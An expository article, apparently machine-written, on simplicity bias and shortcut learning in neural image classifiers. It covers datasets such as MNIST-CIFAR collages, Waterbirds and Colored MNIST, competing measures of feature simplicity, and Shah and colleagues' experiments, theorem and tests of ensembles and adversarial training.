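# Simplicity bias in image classifiers and how to make them learn more diverse features

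## What an image classifier learns when several rules fit the data

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. Developers train it on labeled images, adjusting the network until its answers match the labels. Very different rules can produce the same labels on those images, and researchers who study simplicity bias study which of these rules the network learns.

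Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with an artificial dataset in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. Each image is a collage with a handwritten digit from MNIST above a small colour photograph of a vehicle from CIFAR-10. Images in class A always show a zero above a car, and images in class B always show a one above a truck. The dataset has 50,000 collages for training and 10,000 for testing.

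A network could sort these images by the digit alone, by the vehicle alone, or by weighing both. Each rule labels every training image correctly, and every test image too, because the test collages pair digits with vehicles in the same way. Rules that agree on the training images but disagree on some other images are *competing generalisations*. Here, those other images are the two pairings that the dataset leaves out.

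| Image | In the dataset? | Digit only | Vehicle only | Both together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero above car | yes | A | A | A |
| One above truck | yes | B | B | B |
| Zero above truck | no | A | B | depends on the weighting |
| One above car | no | B | A | depends on the weighting |

To measure how much a network uses each half, Shah and colleagues replace the digit half of each test image with one drawn at random, so that the digit carries no information about the label. A digit-only classifier then drops to 50% accuracy, the same as guessing, while a vehicle-only classifier loses no accuracy. Randomising the vehicle half has the opposite effect. The drop in accuracy measures the network's *reliance* on a feature, meaning any property of the image that carries information about its label.

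An ordinary test set cannot show which rule a classifier has learned, because it comes from the same source as the training images. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a simple example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have sorted the images by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned to use location, so it did very well on new images of the same kind but no better than chance when the objects were in other positions. Nothing in the training data favored shape, the rule people expect a classifier to use.

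*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to adopt simple rules over complex ones that fit the training data equally well or better. For the collage it predicts a network that reads the digit and disregards the vehicle, which is what Shah and colleagues report. The words "or better" matter a good deal. Shah and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a classifier that separates white swans from bears. Colour gets nearly every picture right and fails on polar bears, while shape could get almost all of them right at the price of a more complicated rule. A bias that only broke ties would still leave the network with shape. The stronger claim is that training can settle on colour anyway. (What makes colour "simpler" than shape needs a definition, and researchers have proposed several.)

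### From pixels to an answer

A network receives an image as a list of its pixels' brightness values and passes them through a series of *layers*. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a simple nonlinear function, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without the nonlinear functions, all the layers together could compute only weighted sums of the pixel values. In a fully connected layer, every output depends on every input. A convolutional layer slides one small set of weights across the image, so a pattern gets nearly the same response wherever it appears. This is why Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut with the stars and moons.

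A layer's outputs are its *internal activations*. For each class, the last layer computes a weighted sum of the final activations, called the *logit*, which is the network's score for that class. The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. For example, a logit of 3 for class A and 1 for class B gives A a probability of about 88%. A shuffled vehicle might bring the two logits closer together without changing the network's answer from A, so comparing logits can show effects that comparing answers would miss.

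A network's activations can contain a feature that the last layer gives almost no weight. The feature is then *decodable*, meaning that a separate simple classifier trained on the activations could predict it. But the network barely relies on it, so changing the feature in the image would hardly change the network's answers. Decodability and reliance therefore need to be measured separately.

Training sets the weights. A *loss* scores each answer, and the usual choice for classification, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. In the example above the loss is about 0.13 if A is correct and about 2.1 if B is. *Standard training* looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss over the n training images:

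$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an image, y its label and ℓ the loss. Papers often call this empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. The training program searches for the weights by *gradient descent*. It computes how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates each step from a small random batch of images. One pass through the whole training set is an *epoch*.

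That formula contains no term for digits or vehicles. On the collages, a digit rule, a vehicle rule and a combined rule can all bring the average loss close to zero, so the objective alone does not determine which one the classifier learns. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the outcome to the combined effect of the architecture, the training data, the loss function and the optimiser's search. This effect is the system's *inductive bias*, and simplicity bias is the claim that it favours simple rules.

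### Core and spurious features

Unlike the collages, most real tasks have a *core feature*, which is meant to determine the label and stays valid when conditions change. A *spurious feature*, or shortcut, goes with the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and predicted pneumonia largely from that hospital's rate of the disease. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, observe that "spurious feature" and "shortcut" are largely synonymous, though "spurious" tends to emphasise an accident in how the dataset was assembled, and "shortcut" the ease with which a model picks the feature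 up.

Waterbirds is the most common test bed for this situation. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. Water backgrounds show an ocean or a lake, and land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In training, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The bird always determines the label, so it is the core feature and the background is the spurious one.

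Bird type and background define four groups. The training set has 4,795 images, and the smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56. Given the 95/5 split, the other groups should have roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water, 180 landbirds on water and 3,500 landbirds on land. In the test set, each type of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds, because the rare groups would otherwise have too few images to measure accuracy.

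With groups this uneven, average accuracy depends little on the rare ones. *Worst-group accuracy* is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group. The table shows it for two imaginary classifiers, one that uses only the background and another that uses only the bird and gets 90% of every group right.

| Group | Share of training images | Background only | Bird only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbird on land | 73% | 100% | 90% |
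| Waterbird on water | 22% | 100% | 90% |
| Landbird on water | 4% | 0% | 90% |
| Waterbird on land | 1% | 0% | 90% |
| **Average, weighted by share** | | **95%** | **90%** |
| **Worst group** | | **0%** | **90%** |

The classifier that ignores the bird has the higher average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues measured the same kind of gap between average and worst-group accuracy in a real network, a pretrained ResNet-50 that they trained further on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its average test accuracy, weighted by the training shares as in the table, was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

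That network used more than the background, or its worst group would have scored near zero. It also classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, which a pure background rule would get wrong. It must have fitted these exceptions partly by using the birds and partly, it seems, by memorising particular images. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after one epoch, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, very close to the background-only column. The network therefore seems to learn the background first and the exceptions later. Class imbalance may also explain some of the shortfall, because fewer than a quarter of the training images show waterbirds and an uncertain network would tend to predict "landbird" anyway.

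### Colored MNIST

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) starts with a thought experiment in which a classifier meant to tell cows from camels learns to tell green landscapes from beige ones, and so fails on cows at the beach. The paper's Colored MNIST dataset recreates this problem with coloured digits. Digits 0 to 4 get one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, but 25% of the labels are flipped at random, so even a classifier that recognises every digit can score only 75%. Each digit is then coloured red or green according to its resulting label, except that the colour contradicts the label in 20% of images in one training set, 10% in a second, and 90% in the test set. A rule based on colour is therefore right 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% of the time at test.

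Standard training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% at test, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The same procedure on grey images gave 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% at test.

The Colored MNIST result is weak evidence for simplicity bias, because colour in that dataset is both simpler than digit shape and more reliable during training. A learner with no preference for simplicity would use it too. Hermann and colleagues call these properties *availability*, how easily a network can extract a feature, and *predictivity*, how reliably the feature indicates the label in the training data. In Waterbirds the two properties favour different features. The bird always predicts the label and the background does so only 95% of the time, so a network that relies on the background is using the less predictive feature. The collages hold predictivity nearly equal. The vehicle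 determines the label exactly, but in practice GoogLeNet, a standard image network, reached 95.4% accuracy when Shah and colleagues gave it the vehicle task alone, whereas the networks they trained on the collages reached 100% from the digit.

### From explaining success to explaining failure

Early work treated networks' preference for simple patterns as a benefit. Zhang and colleagues (2017) had shown that large networks can fit training images whose labels are random. Such networks could memorise a whole training set and then fail on new images, yet they usually generalise well when trained on real data. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for an explanation in how networks learn over the course of training. They gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on held-out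 images. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then declined as the network fitted the random labels. To gauge complexity, they also counted the images so close to a decision boundary that an imperceptible change would alter the network's answer. This count rose during training. They concluded that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards, but left open why the solutions found on real data generalise.

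In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez and colleagues explain generalization through the map from each setting of a network's weights to the function the network then computes. If simple functions occupy far more of the space of weights than complex ones, a search through that space will tend to land on a simple function. The mathematics they drew on describes the form this bias takes if it exists, but does not prove that it exists. They argued that many kinds of network should show it.

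On this view, simplicity bias protects against overfitting as long as the simple pattern still holds in new data. In a fictional dialogue at the end of their 2019 paper, Arjovsky and colleagues raised the concern that spurious correlations are often simpler to detect than the phenomenon of interest, so a preference for simple solutions will find them. The following year, Geirhos and colleagues grouped failures of vision, language and game-playing systems under the term "shortcut learning", and they also pointed to gradient descent's tendency to favour simple functions. Shah and colleagues objected that earlier work had presented the bias only as a benefit because it had studied settings in which every predictive feature was simple. Their collages placed a simple and a complex feature side by side to reveal the bias's drawbacks.

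Neither account has replaced the other. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue that the bias hurts when the shortcut is simpler than the core feature and helps when the unreliable cue is more complex. They also argue that the favoured feature changes with the amount of training data, because a complex rule has to prevent enough errors to outweigh its complexity, and with few images it cannot.

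## What makes one feature simpler than another

Testing whether the shortcut in a dataset is simpler than the core feature requires a measure of simplicity. Researchers have proposed about half a dozen, which do not always rank features in the same order, partly because "simplicity bias" refers to two different claims.

### Simple functions and simple features

One claim, about whole functions, is that training tends to arrive at a simple one among all the ways of assigning labels to images. Valle-Pérez and colleagues make this kind of claim in their argument about the map from weights to functions. The other claim, about features, is that when an image contains several predictive features, the network relies on the simplest of them. Shah and colleagues report this for the collages.

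Neither claim implies the other, as Waterbirds can illustrate. Suppose the background is a simple feature and the bird a complex one. A rule that uses only the bird fits all the training images, but a rule that uses only the background gets about 240 wrong. To fit every image, a network that relied on the background would have to memorise the labels of those 240, and "background, with 240 exceptions" may well be a more complicated function than "bird". If so, a learner that always picked the simplest function that fits the data would use the complex feature, while a learner that used the simple feature and memorised the exceptions would learn a more complicated function.

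The claim that simple functions are more probable also has a weak version, that each simple function is more probable than each complex one, and a strong version, that a randomly drawn function is probably simple. The weak version can be true without the strong one because there are so many more complex functions. If every simple function were 100 times as probable as every complex one, but complex functions outnumbered simple ones 10,000 to one, a random draw would still be complex about 99% of the time.

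### Counting pieces and dimensions

A tiny dataset makes the measures easier to compare. Each example consists of two numbers, *u* and *v*. In class A, *u* is 1, and *v* is either 1 or −1 with equal chance. In class B, *u* is −1 and *v* is 0. Either number determines the class by itself. (This is a stripped-down version of a dataset that Shah and colleagues use for their mathematical analysis.)

Shah and colleagues define a feature's simplicity as the number of linear pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The feature *u* needs only one cut, at zero. The feature *v* needs two, for instance at −0.5 and 0.5, because class B lies between the two halves of class A. In general, a feature whose values fall into *k* separate regions with alternating labels, which they call a *k*-slab, needs *k* − 1 pieces. Their experiments mostly use 5-slabs and 7-slabs.

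This count doesn't depend on how well the feature predicts the label. Shah and colleagues also build a "noisy linear" feature by moving 10% of the examples into a narrow band around zero, where the feature's value carries no information. The best possible accuracy falls to 95%, but one cut still achieves it, so the feature remains as simple as *u*. The count is harder to apply to photographs, because a vehicle is not a number that a classifier can cut. For the collages, Shah and colleagues therefore reason by analogy, treating the digit like the linear feature and the vehicle like the slabs.

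Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a definition that does not require anyone to name the features. They treat an image as a point in a space with *d* dimensions, one for each input value, and look for a subspace of far fewer dimensions that accounts for the network's output. Let *P* be the projection onto that subspace and *P*⊥ the projection onto everything perpendicular to it. A network *f* has the bias if, for any two examples,

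$$f\left(Px^{(1)} + P_{\perp}x^{(2)}\right) \approx f\left(x^{(1)}\right)$$

and if a second network, trained only on the perpendicular part, also reaches high accuracy. The formula describes a transplant: take the part of one example that lies in the small subspace, fill in the rest from another example, and check that the output stays the same. The condition on the second network rules out the harmless case in which the ignored part contained nothing useful.

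In the tiny dataset, a network that uses only *u* meets the definition. Combining *u* from class A with *v* from class B gives the point (1, 0), which the network still assigns to A, and a second network could classify perfectly from *v*. A network that used only *v* would also meet the definition, with the roles reversed, so the definition covers networks that use few dimensions of their input but does not rank features. The ranking comes from a theorem in the same paper for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Under certain conditions on the data and the training, if only one coordinate separates the classes with a single cut, the trained network depends on that coordinate alone.

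### Frequency and sensitivity

Other measures are based on how quickly a function's output rises and falls as its input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained networks to reproduce a sum of sine waves. The networks fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. For functions of one variable, Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) calculated in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* that the time needed to learn a wave grows with the square of its frequency, so a wave with ten times the frequency should take about a hundred times as long. In the tiny dataset, the label changes once as *u* goes from −1 to 1 and twice as *v* does, so *u* is simpler by this measure, as it is by the count of linear pieces.

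"Frequency" has a second meaning for images. *Image frequency* is how rapidly brightness varies across a picture, so it is low for a clear sky and high for fine stripes. *Function frequency* is how rapidly the classifier's answer varies as one picture changes into another. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) distinguishes the two and measures function frequency in real image classifiers in two ways.

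One of these measurements adds a wave to the training labels to test whether the network learns it along with the classes. The correct class loses some of its probability to the others, by an amount that rises and falls with the overall magnitude of the image's pixel values. On CIFAR-10, networks learned sufficiently slow waves almost at once and never learned sufficiently fast ones during 250 epochs. The other measurement blends one image gradually into another, usually in 50 to 100 steps, and records how jagged the network's output is along the way. During training on CIFAR-10, the output became smoother between images of the same class and more jagged between images of different classes, a difference that a single number for the complexity of the whole function would hide.

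*Sensitivity* measures take less compute. They add up how much the output changes along such a path, and a large total is meant to indicate a complex function. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, point out that a simple function with large outputs would also get a large total. For example, doubling every logit doubles the sensitivity without changing any answers. They propose dividing the sensitivity to low image frequencies by the sensitivity to high ones, which cancels any such scaling. They tested both measures on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text, after replacing its ReLU functions with smoother ones that should simplify it. Their ratio rose from 1.59 to 2.42 as the smoothing increased, while the older measure stayed at 0.31 or 0.32. A weakness of the ratio is that it assumes simple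 classifiers respond to gradual changes in brightness across an image.

### Degree

Some researchers study features defined by formulas. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses two families of functions whose inputs are each 1 or −1. A *parity* of degree *d* is the product of *d* inputs. A *staircase* of degree *d* is the sum x₁ + x₁x₂ + … + x₁x₂⋯x_d, and the label is 1 if the sum is at least zero and −1 otherwise. Within either family, a higher degree means a more complex feature.

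Degree is a poor guide to simplicity when comparing features from different families. With three inputs, the first input alone gives the correct staircase label for six of the eight possible examples, so a network can start from x₁ and refine its rule. For the parity, no single input or product of two inputs is right more than half the time, so the network has no partly correct rule to refine. Qiu and colleagues note that the work needed to learn a parity grows exponentially with its degree, but only polynomially for a staircase. They consider staircases the better model of real image features because their loss curves look more like those of real features.

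### Description length

A rule can also count as simple if it takes few bits to write down. The ideal measure of this is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, but no general method can compute it. Marty and colleagues estimate a description length with *prequential coding*, which replaces the program with a learning procedure.

Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the images and the same training program. Only the sender has the labels. For each label in turn, both train a network on the labels already sent and use its predictions to encode the next one. A label to which the network gave probability *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits, so a coin-flip guess costs one bit and a confident correct prediction costs almost nothing. By the end, the receiver can train the final network without further help. The bits sent in excess of what the final network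 would have needed are therefore the cost of describing that network:

$$L(p_N) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[-\log_2 p_i(y_i \mid x_i) + \log_2 p_N(y_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

Here p_i is the network trained on the first *i* − 1 labels, and p_N is the final network. As an invented example, suppose that a network shown only *u* guesses at the first 5 labels and predicts the rest perfectly, while a network shown only *v* guesses at the first 40. The descriptions are then 5 bits and 40 bits long. Retraining after every label would take far too long, so Marty and colleagues retrain at a few dataset sizes that grow exponentially. To measure one feature, they shuffle all the others in the training images so that the network can learn only that one.

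On this account, a simple feature is one that a network can learn from few examples. The number of examples needed depends on the network as well as the feature, and a pretrained network might need fewer to learn the same feature. Marty and colleagues use these numbers to predict which feature a network will use at a given dataset size.

### The computation needed to extract a feature

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, measure how much processing a network does before a feature becomes easy to read. They start from a gap in ordinary information theory. Encrypting an image destroys none of its information, since anyone with the key can reverse the process, but a network would find the encrypted image much harder to use. *V-information* closes the gap by counting only the information that a limited set of predictors,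 V, can extract:

$$I_V(x \to z) = H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid x)$$

The two terms are the lowest average losses that predictors in V can reach when they guess the feature's value *z* without the image and with it. Fel and colleagues let V contain only linear predictors. V-information then equals the variance of *z* times R², the share of that variance that the best linear predictor explains. They compute it from the activations f_ℓ(x) of each of *n* layers and define complexity as

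$$K(z, x) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_V(f_\ell(x) \to z)$$

For a feature with variance 1, a score near 0 means that a linear predictor can recover the feature from every layer, and a score near 1 means that it can barely recover it from any. In the tiny dataset, a linear predictor can recover *u* directly from the input but gets nothing from *v*, because *v* averages zero in both classes. A single ReLU layer can turn *v* into its absolute value, which separates the classes perfectly. Averaged over the input and that layer, the score is 0 for *u* and 0.5 for *v*. The score for *v* holds only if the predictor is given *v* alone. A predictor given both numbers could use *u* to determine whether *v* is zero, so V-information cannot separate two features that always occur together, as the digit and the vehicle do in the collages.

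### Ten thousand features of one network

Fel and colleagues applied the score to a ResNet-50 they had trained for 90 epochs on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They broke the network's final activations into 10,000 directions, ten per class. Each direction is a feature, and its value for an image measures how strongly the feature is present. Activations rebuilt from these features gave the same predictions as the originals more than 99% of the time.

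To see what the features respond to, the researchers grouped them into 150 clusters and inspected 30. The simple features included detectors for sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Those of medium complexity included detectors for low-quality images, trademarks and parts of people, although ImageNet has no class for humans. Some of the most complex detected ears, curves, whiskers and insect legs. The simple features also took a shorter route through the network. A ResNet has skip connections that add each block's input to its output, so information can bypass the block's own computation. After about the third block, these connections carried nearly all the information needed for the simplest features, whereas the network built up the complex ones gradually.

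Fel and colleagues then checked how early in training a linear predictor could recover each of the final features from the network's last hidden layer. Complex features tended to appear later, with a moderate correlation of nearly 0.5, so complexity accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in timing.

One study measured a feature's importance as its average contribution to a class's logit, ignoring sign. After the first epoch of training, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By epoch 90, the simple features contributed most. Each complex feature contributed little, but together they still mattered, since removing them progressively lowered the network's accuracy.

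The average complexity of all the features rose quickly during training and then levelled off, but the average for the most important 1% fell as training went on. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, because important features settle into earlier layers, which compute them in fewer steps.

This result has several limitations. The score assumes that each layer presents a feature in the form most convenient for a linear predictor, which Fel and colleagues acknowledge is clearly false early in training. Some early features may therefore have been scored as too complex, which would exaggerate the later decline. They also extracted new features at every epoch, so the top 1% at epoch 10 need not be the same features as at epoch 90. The decline could come from simple features displacing complex ones, without any individual feature becoming simpler. Features that occur in many images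 also score higher on average importance just because they are common. All the results on timing and importance come from one network.

### Three hard cases

For *u* and *v*, every measure that ranks features puts *u* first. Real images are less tidy.

In Fel and colleagues' network, background features are mostly simple and animal parts mostly complex, which fits the usual description of Waterbirds. Part of that difference comes from what the features are, but part may come from their size. If an object covers 4% of the pixels, and replacing any region changes each of its pixels by the same amount, then replacing the object moves the image only about a fifth as far as replacing the background, because distance between images grows with the square root of the number of changed pixels. A classifier that follows the object must therefore change its output about five times as steeply as one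 that follows the background. This makes any small object complex by frequency or sensitivity, even a plain red square in a fixed corner, which is as simple as a feature can be by linear pieces or V-information. Hermann and colleagues' term "availability" fits this case better than "simplicity" does, since the square is easy to overlook despite being easy to describe.

High-frequency textures show how the two meanings of frequency differ. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) made four artificial datasets of four classes each. In each dataset, one class used only a single band of image frequencies, ranging from the lowest band in one dataset to the highest in another. A ResNet-18 learned that class first in all four. They saw something similar in photographs: on ten ImageNet classes, networks quickly learned to recognize zebras,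 whose pictures have unusually strong middle and high frequencies. The artificial datasets show that a fine texture can be among the first things a network learns, but they don't prove that image frequency has no effect on what networks learn first, since the single-band class was also the plainest to look at.

The other measures also give different results for stripes. A given pixel may fall on a dark stripe in one photograph and a light stripe in the next, so a single linear boundary in pixel space detects stripes poorly. A convolutional layer that responds to stripes anywhere in the image, followed by ReLU and averaging, makes them easy to detect. Stripes are therefore complex by the number of linear pieces in pixel space but fairly simple by V-information. A network that relied on them would be complex by Chang and colleagues' ratio. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues did find that CIFAR-10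 networks learned label waves most readily along low image frequencies, but they suggest this may be because natural photographs vary most in those directions.

Measures of simplicity differ most sharply on watermarks. The watermark detectors in Fel and colleagues' network are simple and respond to overlaid text. Marty and colleagues built a different sort of watermark by adding random black-and-white patterns to the rightmost column of pixels in a version of Colored MNIST. Each pattern comes from one of several banks, and a network can use the patterns only by memorising which bank each belongs to, so the description length grows with the number of patterns. But a network that read only that column would depend on a subspace with few dimensions, however many patterns there were. By Morwani and colleagues' definition, such a network could show an extreme simplicity bias while relying on a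 feature that takes thousands of bits to describe.

### The charge of circularity

If a researcher calls colour simpler than shape because networks learn it sooner, it is circular to then explain that networks learn colour sooner because it is simpler. The risk of this circularity depends on what the researcher needs before applying a measure of simplicity.

| Measure | What the researcher needs |
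| --- | --- |
| Linear pieces | The data, with the feature written as numbers |
| Frequency of the labelling rule | The rule itself |
| Degree | The formula, and a comparison within one family |
| Description length by prequential coding | Networks trained on that feature alone |
| Low-dimensional projection | The trained network under study |
| Sensitivity | The trained network under study |
| V-information score | The layers of the trained network under study |

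The charge doesn't apply to the first three, because a researcher can set them before any training and the results can then prove the prediction wrong. However, they apply most cleanly to artificial features. The charge applies more to Qiu and colleagues than the table suggests, because they say they quantify complexity by the time and pattern of learning and use degree to control it.

Fel and colleagues' score is the most vulnerable to circularity. It rates a feature as simple if the network being studied computes it in early layers, but their sedimentation result suggests that a network may move a feature into early layers because it relies on it. Importance could therefore be making features simple by epoch 90, rather than the reverse. This explanation is harder to dismiss because simplicity and importance were not linked after the first epoch. The correlation between simplicity and how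 early in training a feature appears is more secure, because the definition doesn't require features from early layers to appear in early epochs.

If "simple" is defined as "learned first", the claim that networks go on to rely on simple features can still be false. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) cite a counterexample in which ResNets trained on images of single objects learn colour first but come to favour shape.

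Prequential coding defines a feature's simplicity by how easily a network learns it. Marty and colleagues measure this on separate training sets, each with only one informative feature, such as the digit or the colour. The definition therefore does not determine which feature a network will use when both are informative.

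## Experiments in which networks use only the simplest feature

When the digit and the vehicle are both informative, finding out which one a network uses requires testing it after training. Shah and colleagues ran such tests on the collages and on several synthetic datasets. They reported that the networks used only the simplest feature, and they called this bias "extreme".

### The shuffling test

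Shah and colleagues randomly shuffle one feature across the test examples and measure how far accuracy falls. But accuracy may not fall if the network relies on that feature only weakly. Suppose a network's logit for a collage is three times the digit plus the vehicle, where each counts as 1 if it belongs to class A and −1 if it belongs to class B. Normal collages then have logits of 4 or −4. Shuffling the vehicles changes half of the logits to 2 or −2, but every answer is still right. Shah and colleagues therefore also compare the logits before and after shuffling. They also report the AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve), which summarises how well the logits rank one class above the other. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one. In this example the AUC would stay at 1, so only the logits would show the vehicle's influence.

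Shah and colleagues say a network relies exclusively on the simple feature if shuffling that feature lowers accuracy and AUC to 0.5 and scrambles the logits, while shuffling all the complex features together leaves accuracy, AUC and the logits essentially unchanged.

### One simple feature against many complex ones

Each example in the main synthetic dataset has 50 features, of which one is linear and 49 are 5-slabs. Any one of them determines the label. Shah and colleagues then rotate the data at random, so that no single input to the network corresponds to a single feature. A second dataset has no linear feature and instead has one 5-slab, which needs four linear pieces, and 49 7-slabs, which need six each.

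They trained fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks on both datasets, and four standard image architectures (MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) on the collages.

| Dataset | Simplest feature | Other features | AUC, simplest shuffled | AUC, all others shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear and 5-slabs | linear | 49 5-slabs | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| 5-slab and 7-slabs | one 5-slab | 49 7-slabs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
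| Collages | digit | vehicle | 0.50–0.52 | 1.00 |

Shuffling all the complex features left the distribution of logits essentially unchanged, consistent with the AUC results. Even the simplest feature in the second dataset is nonlinear, so the networks' preference was not just for linear boundaries.

A fully connected network with 2,000 hidden units relied only on a single linear feature even when the data also contained 249 features that were more complex. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature and kept the number of training examples the same, the networks reached 100% accuracy using the slabs, so they had enough data and capacity to learn them. Changing the activation function, the optimiser or the scale of the random initial weights did not stop the networks from relying on the simple feature alone, and neither did dropout (switching off random units during training) or a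 penalty on large weights.

The collage result also held for two other sets of classes, one using the digits one and four, the other using airplanes and ships. About half of the collages with shuffled vehicles show a digit from one class above a vehicle from the other. The logits did not reflect this conflict, although the vehicle alone is enough to classify images with 95.4% accuracy. A monitoring system that flagged unfamiliar images by low confidence would therefore have missed these collages.

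### When the simple feature is less reliable

Shah and colleagues also tested a case in which the simplest feature, unlike in the three earlier datasets, could not classify every example correctly. They replaced the linear feature with the noisy version, which allows at most 95% accuracy, and combined it with 49 perfectly predictive 7-slabs. The training set had 40,000 examples.

The experiment tested six sizes of fully connected network, with 180 combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay for each. The best versions reached between 94.0% and 94.9% accuracy on new examples. Shuffling the noisy feature reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Networks of the same sizes reached roughly 100% when trained on the slabs alone, so adding the simple, noisy feature had lowered their accuracy.

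The networks' accuracy on the training set was between 98.4% and 99.9%. Even the best single cut on the noisy feature should reach only about 95%, getting about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples wrong. The network with 99.9% accuracy got only about 40 wrong, yet on new examples it did no better than the cut, so it must have memorised nearly all the exceptions, even though any one of the slabs would have let it classify them correctly. This is the "simple feature plus memorised exceptions" solution that seemed possible in the Waterbirds example.

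The evidence that these networks ignored the slabs is a little weaker than in the earlier experiments, because Shah and colleagues report accuracy here but not logits. The networks may have memorised the exceptions by using the slab values to distinguish them from other examples. If so, shuffling the slab values would change some logits without lowering accuracy on new examples.

Shah and colleagues caution that a fix within gradient descent may exist even if a search over settings fails to find one. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) reports overcoming spurious correlations in simple cases with a modified version of gradient descent.

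### A theorem for one hidden layer

Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a simplified dataset. Each example contains the two numbers *u* and *v* from the tiny dataset described earlier, where *u* separates the classes with one cut and *v* needs two. The other *d* − 2 inputs are random noise.

The theorem makes several assumptions about training:

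- Gradient descent adjusts only the weights into the *k* hidden ReLU units. The weights out of them stay fixed at random values of plus or minus 1/√*k*.
- The initial weights are very small.
- Each step uses a fresh batch, with a number of examples that grows at least as fast as *d*².
- The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *y f*(*x*)), where *y* is the label (1 or −1) and *f*(*x*) is the network's score. An example stops affecting the weights once its score is on the correct side of zero by at least 1.

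Under these conditions, the network very probably classifies almost all new examples correctly after a small number of steps. By then, each hidden unit's weight on *u* is larger than its weight on *v* by a factor of at least roughly √*d*, which is about 100 with 10,000 inputs. The weight on *v* has hardly changed from its initial value.

The proof covers only the start of training, because it requires the hinge loss to be above zero for every example at every step. Later in training, only the hardest examples still affect the weights. The constants in the proof also require more than 10³⁰⁰ inputs. The theorem is therefore best read as describing a mathematical limit, and the evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from the experiments.

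Morwani and colleagues note that the theory in the 2020 paper applies only to "very specialized" datasets. Their own theorem allows any number of complex features with a wide range of distributions, as long as the features are independent of one another within each class. Unlike the earlier theorem, it describes the end result of training, but it assumes that the network is infinitely wide and that training converges.

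### Two standard remedies

An *ensemble* averages the outputs of several networks that start from different random weights. This helps most when the networks make different mistakes. Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on data in which every feature was a 5-slab, so no feature was simplest. Each network learned different slabs, depending on its initial weights. Single networks reached about 75% accuracy from a deliberately small training set, and ensembles of five and ten networks improved on that by roughly 15% and 20%.

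They then tried ensembles on data that combined a noisy linear feature with perfectly predictive 7-slabs. This time the noise affected half of the examples, which limited the linear feature to 75% accuracy. Every network used the linear feature and misclassified the same examples, so ensembles of three, five and ten all stayed at 75%. Scarce data may have contributed to this failure, since single networks had struggled to learn even the 5-slabs from a small training set.

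*Adversarial training* changes each training example in whatever way most increases the loss, up to a fixed limit on the size of the change, and trains the network on the result. This should push the network towards using many features, because an attacker would then have to change all of them to fool it. To test this, Shah and colleagues made a dataset with ten 5-slab features and ten 7-slab features. A classifier that used only the 5-slabs could withstand changes of size up to 0.30, while one that used all twenty features could withstand changes up to 0.62.

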